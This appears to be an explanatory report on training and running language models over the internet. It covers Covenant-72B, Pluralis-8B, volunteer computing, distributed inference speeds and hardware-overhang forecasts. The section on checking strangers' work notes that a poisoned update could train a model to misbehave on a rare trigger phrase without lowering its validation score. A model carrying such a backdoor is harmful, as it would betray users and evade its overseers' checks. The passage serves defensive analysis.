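Prime Intellect made INTELLECT-2 by using reinforcement learning to improve an existing model, Alibaba's QwQ-32B, so the formula doesn't apply to it. The run used more than 800 nodes. The company trained the model's successor, INTELLECT-3, in a conventional data centre.

According to Gensyn's *GPT@home*, volunteers' computers played more than ten million games between 2017 and 2021 to train Leela Zero, a program for the board game Go. Each computer could play its games alone, just as each node in INTELLECT-2 could with its problems.

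### Covenant-72B

Training Covenant-72B took about one and a half times as much compute as training GPT-3 did in 2020. Its developer, Covenant AI, let anyone with suitable equipment join the training run. The run used Bittensor, a network that records contributions on a blockchain (a shared public ledger) and pays for them in its own currency, TAO.

The finished model, Covenant-72B, roughly matched LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023. It scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, against 65.6 for Meta's model, but did worse on five of the seven tests that Lidin and colleagues report. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage, it scored 80.6 against 84.3. Covenant-72B used 57 percent as much compute as LLaMA-2-70B, but the training method may not account for all of that difference, because a team in 2026 could use better training text than Meta had in 2023. Jack Clark,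 a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *ImportAI 449* (2026) that people would have been pleased with such a model in 2023 or 2024 but might find it old-fashioned now.

The run was open to strangers, but few could have afforded to join. Each participant needed at least eight B200 chips, which Cruz estimates cost about $50 an hour to rent, so the run used data-centre chips rather than idle home PCs. At least 70 participants contributed at some point, with a limit of 20 in any one round.

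The settings that Lidin and colleagues report give an estimate of the network's speed. In each 20-minute round, a node took 30 training steps, each on 192 pieces of text of 2,048 tokens, for a total of 11.8 million tokens. With an average of 16.9 nodes, and adding 70 seconds of communication per round, the network processed about 157,000 tokens a second. For a 72-billion-parameter model, that is 7 × 10^16 FLOP/s, the rated speed of about 70 H100s.

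At that pace, the whole run would take about 80 days. Renting the roughly 24 nodes active at any time would cost about $2.4 million at Cruz's price. In December 2025, Epoch AI gave a much higher speed of 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s for the same network. But 20 nodes with eight B200s each are rated at a combined speed of only about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s at 16 bits, so Epoch AI's figure probably isn't the speed the run achieved.

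### Pluralis-8B

The company Pluralis came closer to using ordinary people's computers. It trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model in an open run with more than 1,700 consumer graphics cards, then trained Pluralis-8B between 14 May and 23 June 2026. For Pluralis-8B, it admitted only gaming and workstation cards, plus the L40S, a closely related data-centre card. Avraham and colleagues report that 176 people or organisations contributed 330 nodes over the 40 days, with about 60 connected at once.

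Even among these machines, many were probably rented servers rather than home PCs. The median node had 504 gigabytes of ordinary memory, about thirty times as much as a typical home PC. Two gaming cards, the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090, accounted for 55 percent of the nodes over the whole run but only about 40 percent by late June, when the L40S had become the most common card.

The network processed about 170,000 tokens a second, slightly more than Covenant's, but each token took much less arithmetic because the model was smaller:

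170,000 × 6 × 8.6 × 10^9 ≈ 9 × 10^15 FLOP/s

This is the rated speed of nine H100s. H100s in a data centre achieve about 35 percent of their rated speed, so about 25 of them, or three ordinary AI servers, could have done the same work in the same time. The cards in the network had a combined rated speed of 4 × 10^16 FLOP/s, so they achieved about 22 percent of their rated speed.

Pluralis supplied much of this computing power itself. The run divided the model's layers into seven stages, and only the company's own machines handled the first and last. Those two stages had 30 percent of the network's rated speed but higher utilisation than the others, and the figures for each stage imply that they did about 44 percent of the arithmetic. Pluralis also ran four of the roughly 16 nodes in each middle stage. If these did a quarter of the work there, the company's machines did nearly 60 percent of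 the total. On that assumption, the outside contributors supplied about 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s, equal to the rated speed of four H100s.

Avraham and colleagues counted 669 joins and 607 departures during the run, which had about 60 places, so a node stayed for about three days on average. A new node had to spend 500 training steps catching up with the current model before its work counted fully. At roughly 50 seconds a step, that took about seven hours, or a tenth of an average stay.

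The training withstood these changes well. When many contributors left at the same time, about two thirds of the way through, the model's error rose but recovered within a few thousand steps. In separate tests with a smaller model, training slowed noticeably only when fewer than about 85 percent of the nodes shared their parameters. The software therefore shut down any node that failed to share its parameters in two of three consecutive rounds.

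A card's rated speed was a poor guide to how much work it did. The L40S processed more batches than the RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card with a 40 percent higher rated speed. Nodes with long connection delays did about 40 percent less work than those with short ones, partly because their cards tended to be slower. Bandwidth above the required 200 Mbps made no difference.

Opening the run to outsiders also slowed the shared directory that nodes used to find each other. Looking up or changing an entry took nine to ten times as long as before, sometimes several seconds. Training continued at full speed, but only about 60 outside nodes had slowed the directory this much, so a network of thousands would need a better one.

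### Checking strangers' work

An open network also needs protection against people who send bad updates, whether to sabotage the model or to collect payment without doing the work. In June 2025, Macrocosmos opened training of a 15-billion-parameter model to the public. Cruz says the system collapsed almost immediately under a combination of overload and attacks.

The validator in Covenant AI's run scored updates with a program called Gauntlet. It measures the model's error on a small amount of text, applies one node's update, and measures the error again:

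score = error before the update − error after it

A useful update gets a positive score. The validator tests each update on the text it assigned to the node and on other text. If the update helps more with the other text, the node probably didn't train on its assigned text and may have copied another node's work, so it gets a negative score.

The validator tests only a sample of updates in each round, so it keeps a running rating for each node, similar to a chess rating, to reduce the effect of luck. Nodes must also pass quick checks, such as whether they are working on the current version of the model. The validator then selects updates from the highest-rated nodes for the shared model. Before averaging these updates, the nodes rescale each one relative to the median size so that nobody can dominate the shared model by sending a very large update.

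The method is better at catching lazy participants than subtle attackers. An update can lower the error on ordinary text and still train the model to misbehave when its input contains a rare phrase, and the score wouldn't reveal this. The participants also have to trust whoever runs the validator.

Pluralis relied more on controlling who could join. Its server checked that each new node was running unmodified software and then issued it a signed pass, which the other nodes could verify for themselves. The passes expired quickly, so the company could exclude a node by refusing to renew its pass. Only Pluralis's own machines averaged the nodes' parameters. This made the run more reliable, but it also meant the network could not have continued without the company.

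### What volunteers have given

Volunteers have donated much more computing power to science than to language models. SETI@home, which started in 1999, used people's home computers to search radio telescope recordings for signals from other civilisations. More than 5 million people took part before it closed in 2020, and at its peak it was faster than the largest supercomputer. Each computer worked on its own piece of the recordings and never had to communicate with the others. Gensyn notes that some participants cheated even though the project paid them nothing.

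Folding@home, which simulates how proteins move, set the record for volunteer computing early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when it reached 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s on about 2 million devices. Epoch AI calculates that a network of this speed could do about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, similar to GPT-4's training compute and about 4 percent of Grok 4's.

That figure is optimistic for training because it assumes that the network could stay at its peak for the whole run and lose nothing to communication. The peak was temporary. *Decentralized Training Looms* (Long, 2024) also puts it at half as much, 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, probably because Folding@home has reported its speed in two different ways.

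At its peak, Folding@home had perhaps a thousandth of the combined speed of the world's graphics chips. A thousandth of today's consumer devices would have a rated speed of about 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. If they ran continuously for 100 days at Pluralis-8B's 22 percent utilisation, they could do 3 × 10^25 FLOP, or 6 percent of the compute used to train Grok 4. Many of these devices are phones, which have too little memory to be much help.

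Volunteers may also be harder to recruit for a language model than for research on a new disease during a pandemic. Gensyn argues that donated computing will always be small compared with commercial computing because donors pay all the costs.

Pluralis had more applicants than places. Its server received requests from 612 internet addresses and admitted 208 of them at least once. It refused 3.3 million requests, far more than the number of applicants, because a single applicant's software often sent thousands. If all 612 had joined at once and worked as well as those admitted, they would have supplied about 4 × 10^16 FLOP/s. Training Grok 4 at that speed would take about 400 years.

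### Paying participants

Bitcoin is the best evidence that payment can attract far more hardware than goodwill can. Its miners compete to solve a numerical puzzle, and the winner receives new coins. Epoch AI values their equipment at about $30 billion, based on the network's total speed and one mining company's costs. For the same money, a company could build a gigawatt-scale AI data centre and train a model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP, about as much as the largest training run of late 2026.

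Bitcoin's machines can't do that training because their chips perform only the calculation the puzzle requires, so they add nothing to the world's usable AI compute. The comparison only gives an idea of how much people might invest in a network that pays them.

Paying people fairly would also be harder in a training network than in Bitcoin. Anyone can check a winning Bitcoin answer with a single quick calculation, but Gauntlet has to run a large model just to estimate an update's value. Bitcoin miners can't use their machines for much else, but the owner of an H100 can rent it to an AI company, so a training network has to match the rental price.

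Covenant AI's participants received TAO, a currency whose value can change quickly. According to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, left Bittensor on 10 April 2026 and sold about $10 million worth of TAO. Dare accused one of Bittensor's founders of controlling a network that was supposed to have no central control. TAO lost between 20 and 28 percent of its value within hours. Anyone renting B200s to earn TAO lost the same share of their income, but their rent stayed the same.

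Other participants restarted the project from its published code, so the network didn't depend entirely on the company. In May, they announced plans to train a trillion-parameter model. At 20 tokens per parameter, training would take 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, or more than 50 years on a network with the average speed of Covenant's. In mid-2026, Cruz, whose company also works on Bittensor, still described Orion-100B as the largest run the company knew of.

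Participants could also earn money from the finished model, but this is difficult if everyone has a copy. Covenant AI published its model for anyone to use, so nobody has to pay the people who trained it. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) argues that large open runs will remain uneconomic unless contributors can recover their costs, and proposes a way to prevent contributors from taking a copy of the model.

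The proposal starts from the kind of training Pluralis uses, where each node holds only some of the layers. A determined participant could still leave and rejoin several times to collect every part. To prevent this, the network regularly changes the numbers on both sides of each boundary between nodes. If A and B are the tables of numbers on either side, and R is a random table that has an inverse, then:

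(A × R) × (R⁻¹ × B) = A × B

The model's answers stay the same, but a copy of A from one day no longer works with a copy of B from another. In tests on models with billions of parameters, up to 10,000 such changes did not harm performance. This would let a network charge for its model and share the income, but the model would not be open as Covenant-72B is.

### Whether these networks can catch up

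Epoch AI concluded in December 2025 that training a frontier model over the internet is technically feasible, and it doesn't expect unreliable machines or untrustworthy participants to prevent it. But it concluded that internet training networks are unlikely to gather enough compute this decade. It also thinks the big AI companies have little reason to help, since they can afford data centres that do the job more efficiently.

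The largest internet training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the largest company runs. If both trends continued, the internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years, in 2031. Epoch AI doubts that the 20-fold growth can last that long. A training network the size of Folding@home or Bitcoin could train models with 50 to 5,000 times as much compute as the largest internet runs of 2025. Epoch AI thinks this allows three to six more years of rapid growth. But at 20-fold a year, even a 5,000-fold increase would take less than three years, so the networks would reach Bitcoin's scale well before they caught up with the companies.

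Growth has also been slower recently. From INTELLECT-1 in late 2024 to Covenant-72B in March 2026, the compute of the largest run in the table rose eightfold, or roughly fivefold a year. That is only about the growth rate Epoch AI gives for the companies' runs. Unless somebody has finished a much larger run since March, the gap is now wider than it was at the end of 2025.

The people building these networks are more hopeful, and they stand to profit if others agree. Long, of Pluralis, points out that Bitcoin mining used an average of 17 gigawatts in 2022, while the 350,000 H100s that Meta planned to own by the end of 2024 would use about 0.24 gigawatts. The comparison soon became outdated, since by the end of 2025 OpenAI alone had about eight times as much power as those H100s would use.

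Long also argues that the cost of training matters less than the quality of the result. Users can easily switch to the best model, so a network that trained it could earn back a higher training cost. This works only if the network becomes larger than its competitors' data centres. Long suggests the network could get there by starting with small models for particular jobs, which would be useful long before it could train a leading one.

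Cruz argues from price. One copy of Orion-100B ran on 16 rented A100s for about $20 an hour, compared with $50 for a Covenant node, and a person could join with a single chip for $1.25. This makes it much easier to take part, but the computing costs more for the same speed. Sixteen A100s have the rated speed of five H100s, so they cost $4 per H100e an hour. The eight B200s in a Covenant node have the speed of about 20 H100s, so they cost $2.50. Macrocosmos hopes to lower its price by using chips that their owners can reclaim at short notice, which rent at discounts of up to 90 percent.

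Gaming cards that people already own are more likely to save money, because the network might pay for little more than electricity. Repeating Grok 4's training in 100 days would take about 1.25 million RTX 5090s at 22 percent utilisation. The cards would use about $300 million of electricity at 17 cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly what American households pay. Renting enough H100s for the same work would cost about $600 million at August 2025 prices and $1.8 billion at the price Google agreed to pay SpaceX.

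That leaves some money to reward the owners. But the estimate assumes that training on over a million home computers takes no more arithmetic than training in a data centre. If it took six times as much, as Epoch AI's rough extrapolation suggests for 10,000 nodes, the electricity alone would cost as much as renting the H100s at the higher price.

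## Running one model on many networked machines

Networked machines can also run a finished model, including one that a company trained in its own data centre. They can run a single copy split across the machines, many separate copies that each serve their own users, or many copies that divide up a job and exchange results.

Hardware that can run many separate copies of a small model well can be nearly useless for running one large model. For example, 42 homes might each have an RTX 4090 gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory. A model with 32 billion parameters at 4 bits each fills 16 gigabytes, so every card can hold its own copy. Each card can read those weights about 60 times a second, once per token, so the 42 cards can generate up to 2,500 tokens a second in total without exchanging any data. Together, the cards also have just enough memory for one trillion-parameter model at 8 bits,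 but split across the homes, that model would generate only about one token every two seconds.

### How a split model writes

A language model's layers run in order, each using the previous layer's output. After the last layer, the model produces a token, which becomes part of the input for the next pass. The model therefore can't start computing the second token of an answer until every layer has run for the first.

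Training doesn't have this problem because the whole text is known in advance, so the layers can process all its tokens together. According to *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues, 2023), when n groups of layers run on different machines, the number of exchanges is proportional to n for training on a text of t tokens and to n × t for writing the same text.

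Each machine stores the KV cache for its own layers, so only the newest token's activations have to travel. In a model the size of GPT-3, these are 12,288 numbers, or 24 kilobytes at 16 bits, which a typical home connection can upload in about 3 milliseconds. The delay before the data arrives is usually much longer. If it is 50 milliseconds, the trillion-parameter example works out like this:

1,000 GB / 24 GB per card ≈ 42 cards

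42 hops × 0.05 seconds ≈ 2.1 seconds per token

A 1,000-token answer takes 35 minutes. If 50 billion of the parameters are active, sending the data and doing the arithmetic add only about 0.13 seconds per token, so faster chips would hardly help.

Splitting each layer between machines would be far slower. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Prima.cpp* that a 70-billion-parameter model split this way needs 160 exchanges per token. They measured 150 milliseconds per exchange over home Wi-Fi, so the exchanges would add 24 seconds to every token.

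The chain of 42 cards can still serve many people. With one user, each card works for about a millisecond and then waits two seconds for the next token, time it could spend on other users' tokens. Suppose the cards handle users in groups of ten and spend 25 milliseconds on each group, long enough to read all their weights once. The chain then finishes 40 groups, or 400 tokens, a second, although each user waits about three seconds per token. In practice this would take more than 42 cards, because the weights leave only 8 gigabytes free for everyone's conversations.

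A slow chain of machines is acceptable when nobody is waiting for a particular answer. For example, according to Epoch AI, Prime Intellect split a model's layers between machines to generate training data in the SYNTHETIC-2 project.

### Shortening the chain

The simplest way to reduce the delay is to use machines with more memory. Sixteen machines with 64 gigabytes each could hold the trillion-parameter model and would cut the delay to 0.8 seconds per token. Two machines with 512 gigabytes each would cut it to 0.1 seconds. Storing the weights at 4 bits instead of 8 halves the number of machines needed, usually with a small loss of quality.

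Fewer machines can produce more text in total. In *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization*, Chen, Duan and colleagues (2026) ran a 30-billion-parameter model on three gaming cards over slow links. Moving the stored conversations into the computers' ordinary memory let the model fit on two cards, and total output rose by 22 percent.

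Sparse models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, do much less to shorten the chain. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 896 groups of parameters called experts and uses 16 for each token, plus some shared ones. The Chinese technology article *Kimi K3开源最大的好处，不是给你下载来用* (爱范儿, 2026) points out that this saves arithmetic but not memory. The next token may need different experts, so the machines have to store all of them. Every token still goes through every layer, and so through every machine.

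In another method, speculative decoding, a small, fast model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, keeping those that match what it would have generated. If each pass yields three tokens on average, the 42-card chain takes 0.7 seconds per token, and the 1,000-token answer takes 12 minutes.

But the machines have to send data for every guess, including the wrong ones. Chen and colleagues worked out when drafting is worthwhile. Leaving out computing time, the bandwidth S must satisfy:

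S > B × (N − a) × D / ((a − 1) × t)

B is the number of users served together, N the number of tokens drafted for each user, a the average number of tokens gained per pass, D the data per token and t the delay per hop. Suppose the small model drafts eight tokens for each user, of which three are gained, with 14 kilobytes of data per drafted token and a delay of 50 milliseconds. One user then needs about 6 Mbps, which most home connections can manage. Thirty-two users need more than 180 Mbps, three times a typical home upload speed, so drafting would slow them down. In tests by Chen and colleagues, drafting was the best choice only on the 45-gigabit data-centre network, and their software turned drafting off on slower networks.

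Data centres benefit from drafting too. *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (2026) reports that a version in which the large model generates its own guesses cut the cost of fast replies on Nvidia's GB300 chips from about $2.35 to $0.11 per million tokens.

### Measured speeds

*Petals* (2022), the best-known early system, let volunteers run large models together. The user's computer found a chain of servers that together held all the model's layers.

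While generating text, a Petals client keeps a copy of everything it has sent to each server. If a server goes offline, a replacement can use that copy to rebuild the lost KV cache. Borzunov and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model with a 1 percent chance of failure at every transfer. Petals generated about two tokens a second, while a system that restarted after each failure couldn't finish 1,024 tokens in an hour.

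Their largest test over the real internet ran BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, on 14 servers in Europe and North America. The model generated 0.8 tokens a second. When the same servers processed 64 existing passages at once, they handled 179 tokens a second, more than 200 times as many. In a separate test on three data-centre chips, cutting the bandwidth to a tenth barely affected generation speed, but raising the round-trip delay to 100 milliseconds reduced it by about a quarter.

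The table compares Petals with later systems. BloomBee is the system by Chen and colleagues, who artificially limited its links to 20 Mbps.

| System | Model size | Machines | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petals, 2023 | 176 billion | 14 servers on two continents | 0.8 |
| Petals, 2023 | 70 billion | 3 older data-centre cards, 100 ms round trip | 1.6 |
| prima.cpp, 2025 | 70 billion | Mac, laptop, desktop and phone on Wi-Fi | 1.5, or 2.3 with drafting |
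| prima.cpp, 2025 | 32 billion | Home devices on Wi-Fi | 26 with drafting |
| BloomBee, 2026 | 30 billion | 3 RTX 5090s, 20 Mbps | 67 in total, about 2 for each of 32 requests |

BloomBee's total output was 1.76 times that of Petals on the same machines. Chen and colleagues designed BloomBee for work such as processing large sets of documents, where total output matters more than a quick reply.

The home devices that Li and colleagues used didn't have enough memory for the 70-billion-parameter model, so they loaded some layers from disk while other devices were working. The desktop alone took ten seconds per token, about 15 times as long as the four devices together. But for models of up to 14 billion parameters, the software used only the desktop, because the other devices would have slowed it down.

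Tong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Parallax*, built this trade-off into the way their system assigns layers to machines. It chooses the number of copies, k, that gives the highest score:

score = k^α / (computing time + machines per copy × delay)

Running more copies of the model can serve more users, while using fewer machines per copy gives faster answers. The parameter α sets the balance. On seven gaming cards in separate data centres, Parallax completed up to 3.6 times as many requests per second as an earlier system.

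All these speeds are far below those of data centres. According to *Inference economics of language models* (2025), the fastest commercial service for a 70-billion-parameter model in 2024 ran at about 150 tokens a second, excluding Groq, which uses its own specialised chips. By July 2026, data-centre chips could serve the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek V4 Pro at 100 tokens a second per user, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Overview*.

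### What the best open models need

Running a model on your own machines requires its weights, which the strongest companies keep secret. The best open-weight model of late 2026 is probably Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active. 问舟 (2026) reports in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* that the model ranked first among open models and thirteenth overall on Agent Arena, which rates models by how well they serve real users.

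The next table shows how many 24-gigabyte cards are needed to hold the weights of several open models at 4 bits per parameter, and the delay if every hop takes 50 milliseconds.

| Model | Parameters | Weights at 4 bits | Cards | Delay per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 59 | 3 seconds |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 800 GB | 34 | 1.7 seconds |
| GLM-5.3 | 744 billion | 372 GB | 16 | 0.8 seconds |
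| Qwen 3.5 | 397 billion | 199 GB | 9 | 0.45 seconds |
| gpt-oss | 120 billion | 60 GB | 3 | 0.15 seconds |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 16 GB | 1 | none |

A few consumer machines have much more memory than a gaming card. Apple sold a version of its 2025 Mac Studio with 512 gigabytes, enough to hold GLM-5.3. Four of them, at nearly $10,000 each, could hold Kimi K3.1 Pro. Reading the 52 gigabytes of weights needed for each token would take them about 0.065 seconds, so in one room they could generate at most 15 tokens a second. In four different homes, with a delay of 50 milliseconds per hop, they could generate almost four a second, slightly faster than people speak. Real systems would be slower, but a large model can run over the internet at a useful speed if a few machines hold all of it.

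Most people's machines are much smaller. 爱范儿 calculated that Kimi K3, which is the same size, would need at least 25 Mac minis with 64 gigabytes of memory each. Moonshot AI recommends running it on 64 or more data-centre chips.

### Whether a slow mind is human-level

The 42-card chain generates text about seven times more slowly than a person speaks. This comparison understates how slow the chain is for AI agents, which write long passages of reasoning that nobody reads. Epoch AI notes that models used to be considered fast enough if they matched human reading speed, but that agents have made this standard obsolete.

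The time a whole job takes is a more useful comparison. Suppose a person needs eight hours for a job and a model must write 360,000 tokens to do it. At 100 tokens a second, the model finishes in an hour. On the 42 cards it takes 210 hours, 26 times as long as the person. If the model must write ten times as many tokens, the job takes nearly three months on the cards, about 260 times as long as the person.

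A simulated brain could face a similar problem. Signals between neighbouring neurons take roughly a millisecond, and signals between distant regions often take ten or more. A simulation that waits 50 milliseconds for a signal that takes ten in the brain runs five times slower than the brain. If neighbouring neurons are on different machines, it runs about 50 times slower.

Such a slow system could reasonably be called human-level. A proof is just as correct if it took a year to write, and a system that can eventually solve every problem a person can has the same abilities in one important sense. Its owners could also speed it up later by moving it to better machines, without discovering anything new about intelligence.

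But the working definition implies something near human speed. A system 260 times slower than a person couldn't hold a conversation, deal with a customer or fix a fault in time. Even running around the clock, it would need more than fifty years to do what an employee does in one. Running thousands of copies wouldn't speed up a job in which each step depends on the last. A system only two or three times slower than a person, though, could still do many jobs.

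### Many small models instead of one large one

Small models avoid the network delay because each fits on one machine. Copies of a small model can also work together over ordinary connections. If one copy works for ten minutes and then sends the others a 1,000-word report, the report arrives in less than a tenth of a second. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) notes that agents can already work much faster than people, though the quality of their work varies.

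Large numbers help most when it is easy to check an answer. If a small model solves a problem with probability p, and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, 300 independent attempts give a 95 percent chance that at least one succeeds. This method would work well for tasks whose results a computer can check, such as writing a program that must pass tests or proving a theorem formally. Small models could also specialise, as people in a company do, and together finish work that none of them could do alone.

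But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. If none of them can find the key idea, p is zero and extra attempts don't help. Many jobs also have no quick test of success, so at least one model in the group must be able to recognise good work. Li and colleagues say, without testing it, that a model needs at least 32 billion parameters to plan and use tools reliably. That threshold has probably fallen since 2025. Smaller models still have less room to store knowledge, though looking facts up can make up for some of that.

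A network could combine the two approaches by having small models write and a large one check. The 42-card chain would take 35 minutes to write 1,000 tokens, but it could read a draft of that length in under a minute and a half, because all the tokens can go through the layers together. The large model would then write only the parts that the small ones got wrong.

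## Hardware overhang: what follows if the machines already suffice

If existing hardware can run human-level AI, the first such system may soon be one of many, because its developer could start as many copies as the available chips allow without waiting for new ones. Forecasters call this a hardware overhang. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) defines it as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time somebody develops the software. If the software instead arrives while hardware is still expensive, powerful AI stays rare for a while.

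### Hardware that waits for software

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the idea of hardware overhang widely known, but the idea dates back to at least 2010. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examines the claim that cheap hardware would soon lead to human-level AI. Sandberg's summary of their talk, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), compares two cases.

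If hardware is the main obstacle, researchers will build the first human-level AI on the largest computer they can afford and will have little computing power left for a second copy. If software is the main obstacle, hardware will keep improving for years after it is good enough, so when someone finds the right algorithm, it will be cheap to run and many copies could follow at once. Sandberg concluded that human-level AI would have gradual effects if it came early and sudden ones if it came late.

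Bostrom used the idea to discuss how quickly a human-level AI might become superintelligent. *Superintelligence 6*, part of Katja Grace's 2014 reading group on the book, gives Bostrom's formula, which in plain words is:

rate of improvement = effort applied / difficulty of improving

With spare hardware, a project could grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more machines. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) add in *Why We Need Friendly AI* that AIs copied across the world's hardware could soon outnumber people.

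Grace doubted that much spare hardware would be left by the time AI reached human level, because researchers would already have used plenty of it if it was cheap and could partly make up for poor software. One reader replied that the right algorithm might be so different from earlier ones that extra hardware wouldn't help until someone found it. The evidence since then mostly supports Grace, because developers have bought more hardware for each generation of models instead of waiting for a better algorithm.

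### Other uses of the phrase

People use "overhang" to mean several things. *Taboo “compute overhang”* reports that when Zach Stein-Perlman asked some friends in 2023 what it meant, the most common answer was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. Stein-Perlman thinks this isn't a useful concept, because with good enough methods very little hardware would be enough. A claim that hardware suffices is therefore not very informative unless it specifies the methods.

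LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* applies the term to situations where new algorithms exploit existing computers far better than earlier algorithms did. Its example is a production-planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of 43,000.

Stein-Perlman thinks people should probably avoid the term or define it whenever they use it, and that the best candidate for a standard definition is the extent to which developers could quickly make the largest training runs bigger. This sense comes up in debates about pausing AI development. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* asks whether a developer that stopped enlarging its training runs would later catch up to the size they would otherwise have reached, or just resume growth at the old rate. If the largest runs normally grow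 3.6-fold a year and chip sales continue, a developer that caught up after a two-year pause would make a 13-fold jump.

Chip sales might slow, though. In the discussion of *Against argument from overhang risk*, its author argues that hardware progress depends on demand from AI developers, which a pause would reduce. A commenter replies that people would use existing models more and more, so chipmakers would still have customers.

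### One trained model, many copies

The argument in AI Impacts' sense now usually goes like this:

1. Training a human-level model takes far more compute than running one copy.
2. When training ends, the developer can use the same chips to run copies.
3. So the first human-level model will soon exist in a large number of copies.

This version doesn't require a long wait for software. Sandberg expected few spare copies in the hardware-limited case because he considered only the computing power needed to run the AI. If training the AI takes much more computing power than running it, even a developer that spends all it can afford on training will have enough to run many copies.

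For a language model with N active parameters, trained on D tokens in t seconds, the chips do 6ND/t FLOP/s of useful work. A copy that writes s tokens a second needs 2Ns FLOP/s. Dividing one by the other gives:

copies = 3D / (s × t)

Model size cancels out when estimating how many copies the training chips could run, because doubling it doubles the compute needed for both training and running. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens in about 78 days. If the 16,384 chips it used ran copies as efficiently as they trained the model, they could run about 170,000 copies at 40 tokens a second each.

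A writer called devrandom made a similar estimate in *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (2024), starting from the speed of a single chip. One H100 could write about 2,000 tokens a second with Llama 3 70B, and Meta's training cluster had about 24,000 H100s:

(2,000 / 40) × 24,000 = 1.2 million copies

The result is higher mainly because this model has a sixth as many parameters. At 2,000 tokens a second, the chip does useful work at 28 percent of its rated speed, which is possible with short conversations but not long ones.

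devrandom assumed that the ratio between training and running would also hold for a human-level model, because a person growing up takes in at least as much data as Llama 3 did. Twenty years at 10 million bits a second is about 6 × 10^15 bits, compared with 2 × 10^14 for Llama 3. By the formula above, a model that learned from more data in the same time would leave room for more copies, since its developer would need a larger cluster.

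AI 2027 based its April 2025 forecast on memory bandwidth. In its scenario, a leading company uses 6 percent of its chips to run AI researchers. In early 2027 these chips would run 300,000 copies, each writing 230 tokens a second, roughly 20 times the speed of human thought. By the end of the year there would be 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second. The forecast's summary instead gives about a million copies at 50 times human speed.

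These figures depend on a hypothetical chip with 17.8 terabytes of memory, more than 200 times as much as an H100. It could hold a model of 10 trillion parameters at 4 bits each and still have room for 440 conversations of 20,000 tokens. With a thousand such chips, the company could choose to run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second.

The largest training run of late 2026 probably used the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s, or 480,000 Blackwell chips. Based on Epoch AI's estimates for Kimi K2.6, that many Blackwell chips running the model could generate 2.8 billion tokens a second from 8,000-token prompts, but only 70 million from 128,000-token prompts. The table compares the results.

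| Model | Hardware | Tokens per second per copy | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 H100s | 40 | 170,000 |
| Llama 3 70B (devrandom) | 24,000 H100s | 40 | 1.2 million |
| AI 2027, early 2027 | 400,000 H100e | 230 | 300,000 |
| AI 2027, late 2027 | 1 million H100e | 430 | 600,000 |
| Kimi K2.6, short prompts | 1.2 million H100e | 50 | 56 million |
| Kimi K2.6, long prompts | 1.2 million H100e | 50 | 1.4 million |

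None of the existing models in the table is human-level, so the copy counts apply to a human-level model only if running it takes no more compute than running these models.

It is also unclear how much a million copies would change. One reader of devrandom's post noted that the world already has 8 billion human minds. devrandom answered that people are poorly organised and mostly busy keeping civilisation going, while the copies could all work on improving AI. Developers could also teach every copy a new skill at once with a single update. The reader asked why, if more researchers were all it took to speed up AI, more of those 8 billion people weren't already working on it.

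### Memory and long reasoning

Jacob Cannell disputed devrandom's estimate, arguing that memory would limit the number of copies before arithmetic did. Copies on the same chips can share the model's weights, but each needs its own KV cache. Cannell supposed that a human-level model has 100 trillion parameters and that each copy's cache takes 1 percent as much memory as the weights. A million copies would then need about 10 million chips.

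devrandom asked whether training wouldn't need the extra memory too. Cannell answered that training gets much more work out of each byte in memory, because it doesn't have to produce tokens one at a time. Another commenter pointed out that AI companies charged only three to five times as much for the tokens a model writes as for those it reads, so writing couldn't be vastly less efficient. Cannell replied that the prices were averages over many customers, whose requests often needed very little of this memory.

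The 40-fold difference between short and long prompts in the table supports Cannell's view that context length matters a great deal, though some of the difference arises simply because longer prompts have more text to process. A human-level worker would presumably need long contexts, because most jobs depend on remembering earlier work.

Each copy might also need to do far more reasoning than current models. The hypothetical human-level system considered earlier had ten times as many parameters as a large 2026 model and ran 100 streams of reasoning in parallel. If each copy therefore needs a thousand times as much hardware, the 1.2 million H100e could support only about 1,400 copies with long prompts, or 56,000 with short ones.

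devrandom's original post had already mentioned one way this could happen. According to *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, a group of weaker models might reach human level together before any single model did, using more hardware per system and leaving room for fewer copies. After OpenAI released its o-series models, which reason at length before they answer, devrandom thought human-level AI might well be very expensive to run at first, which "would mean much less overhang".

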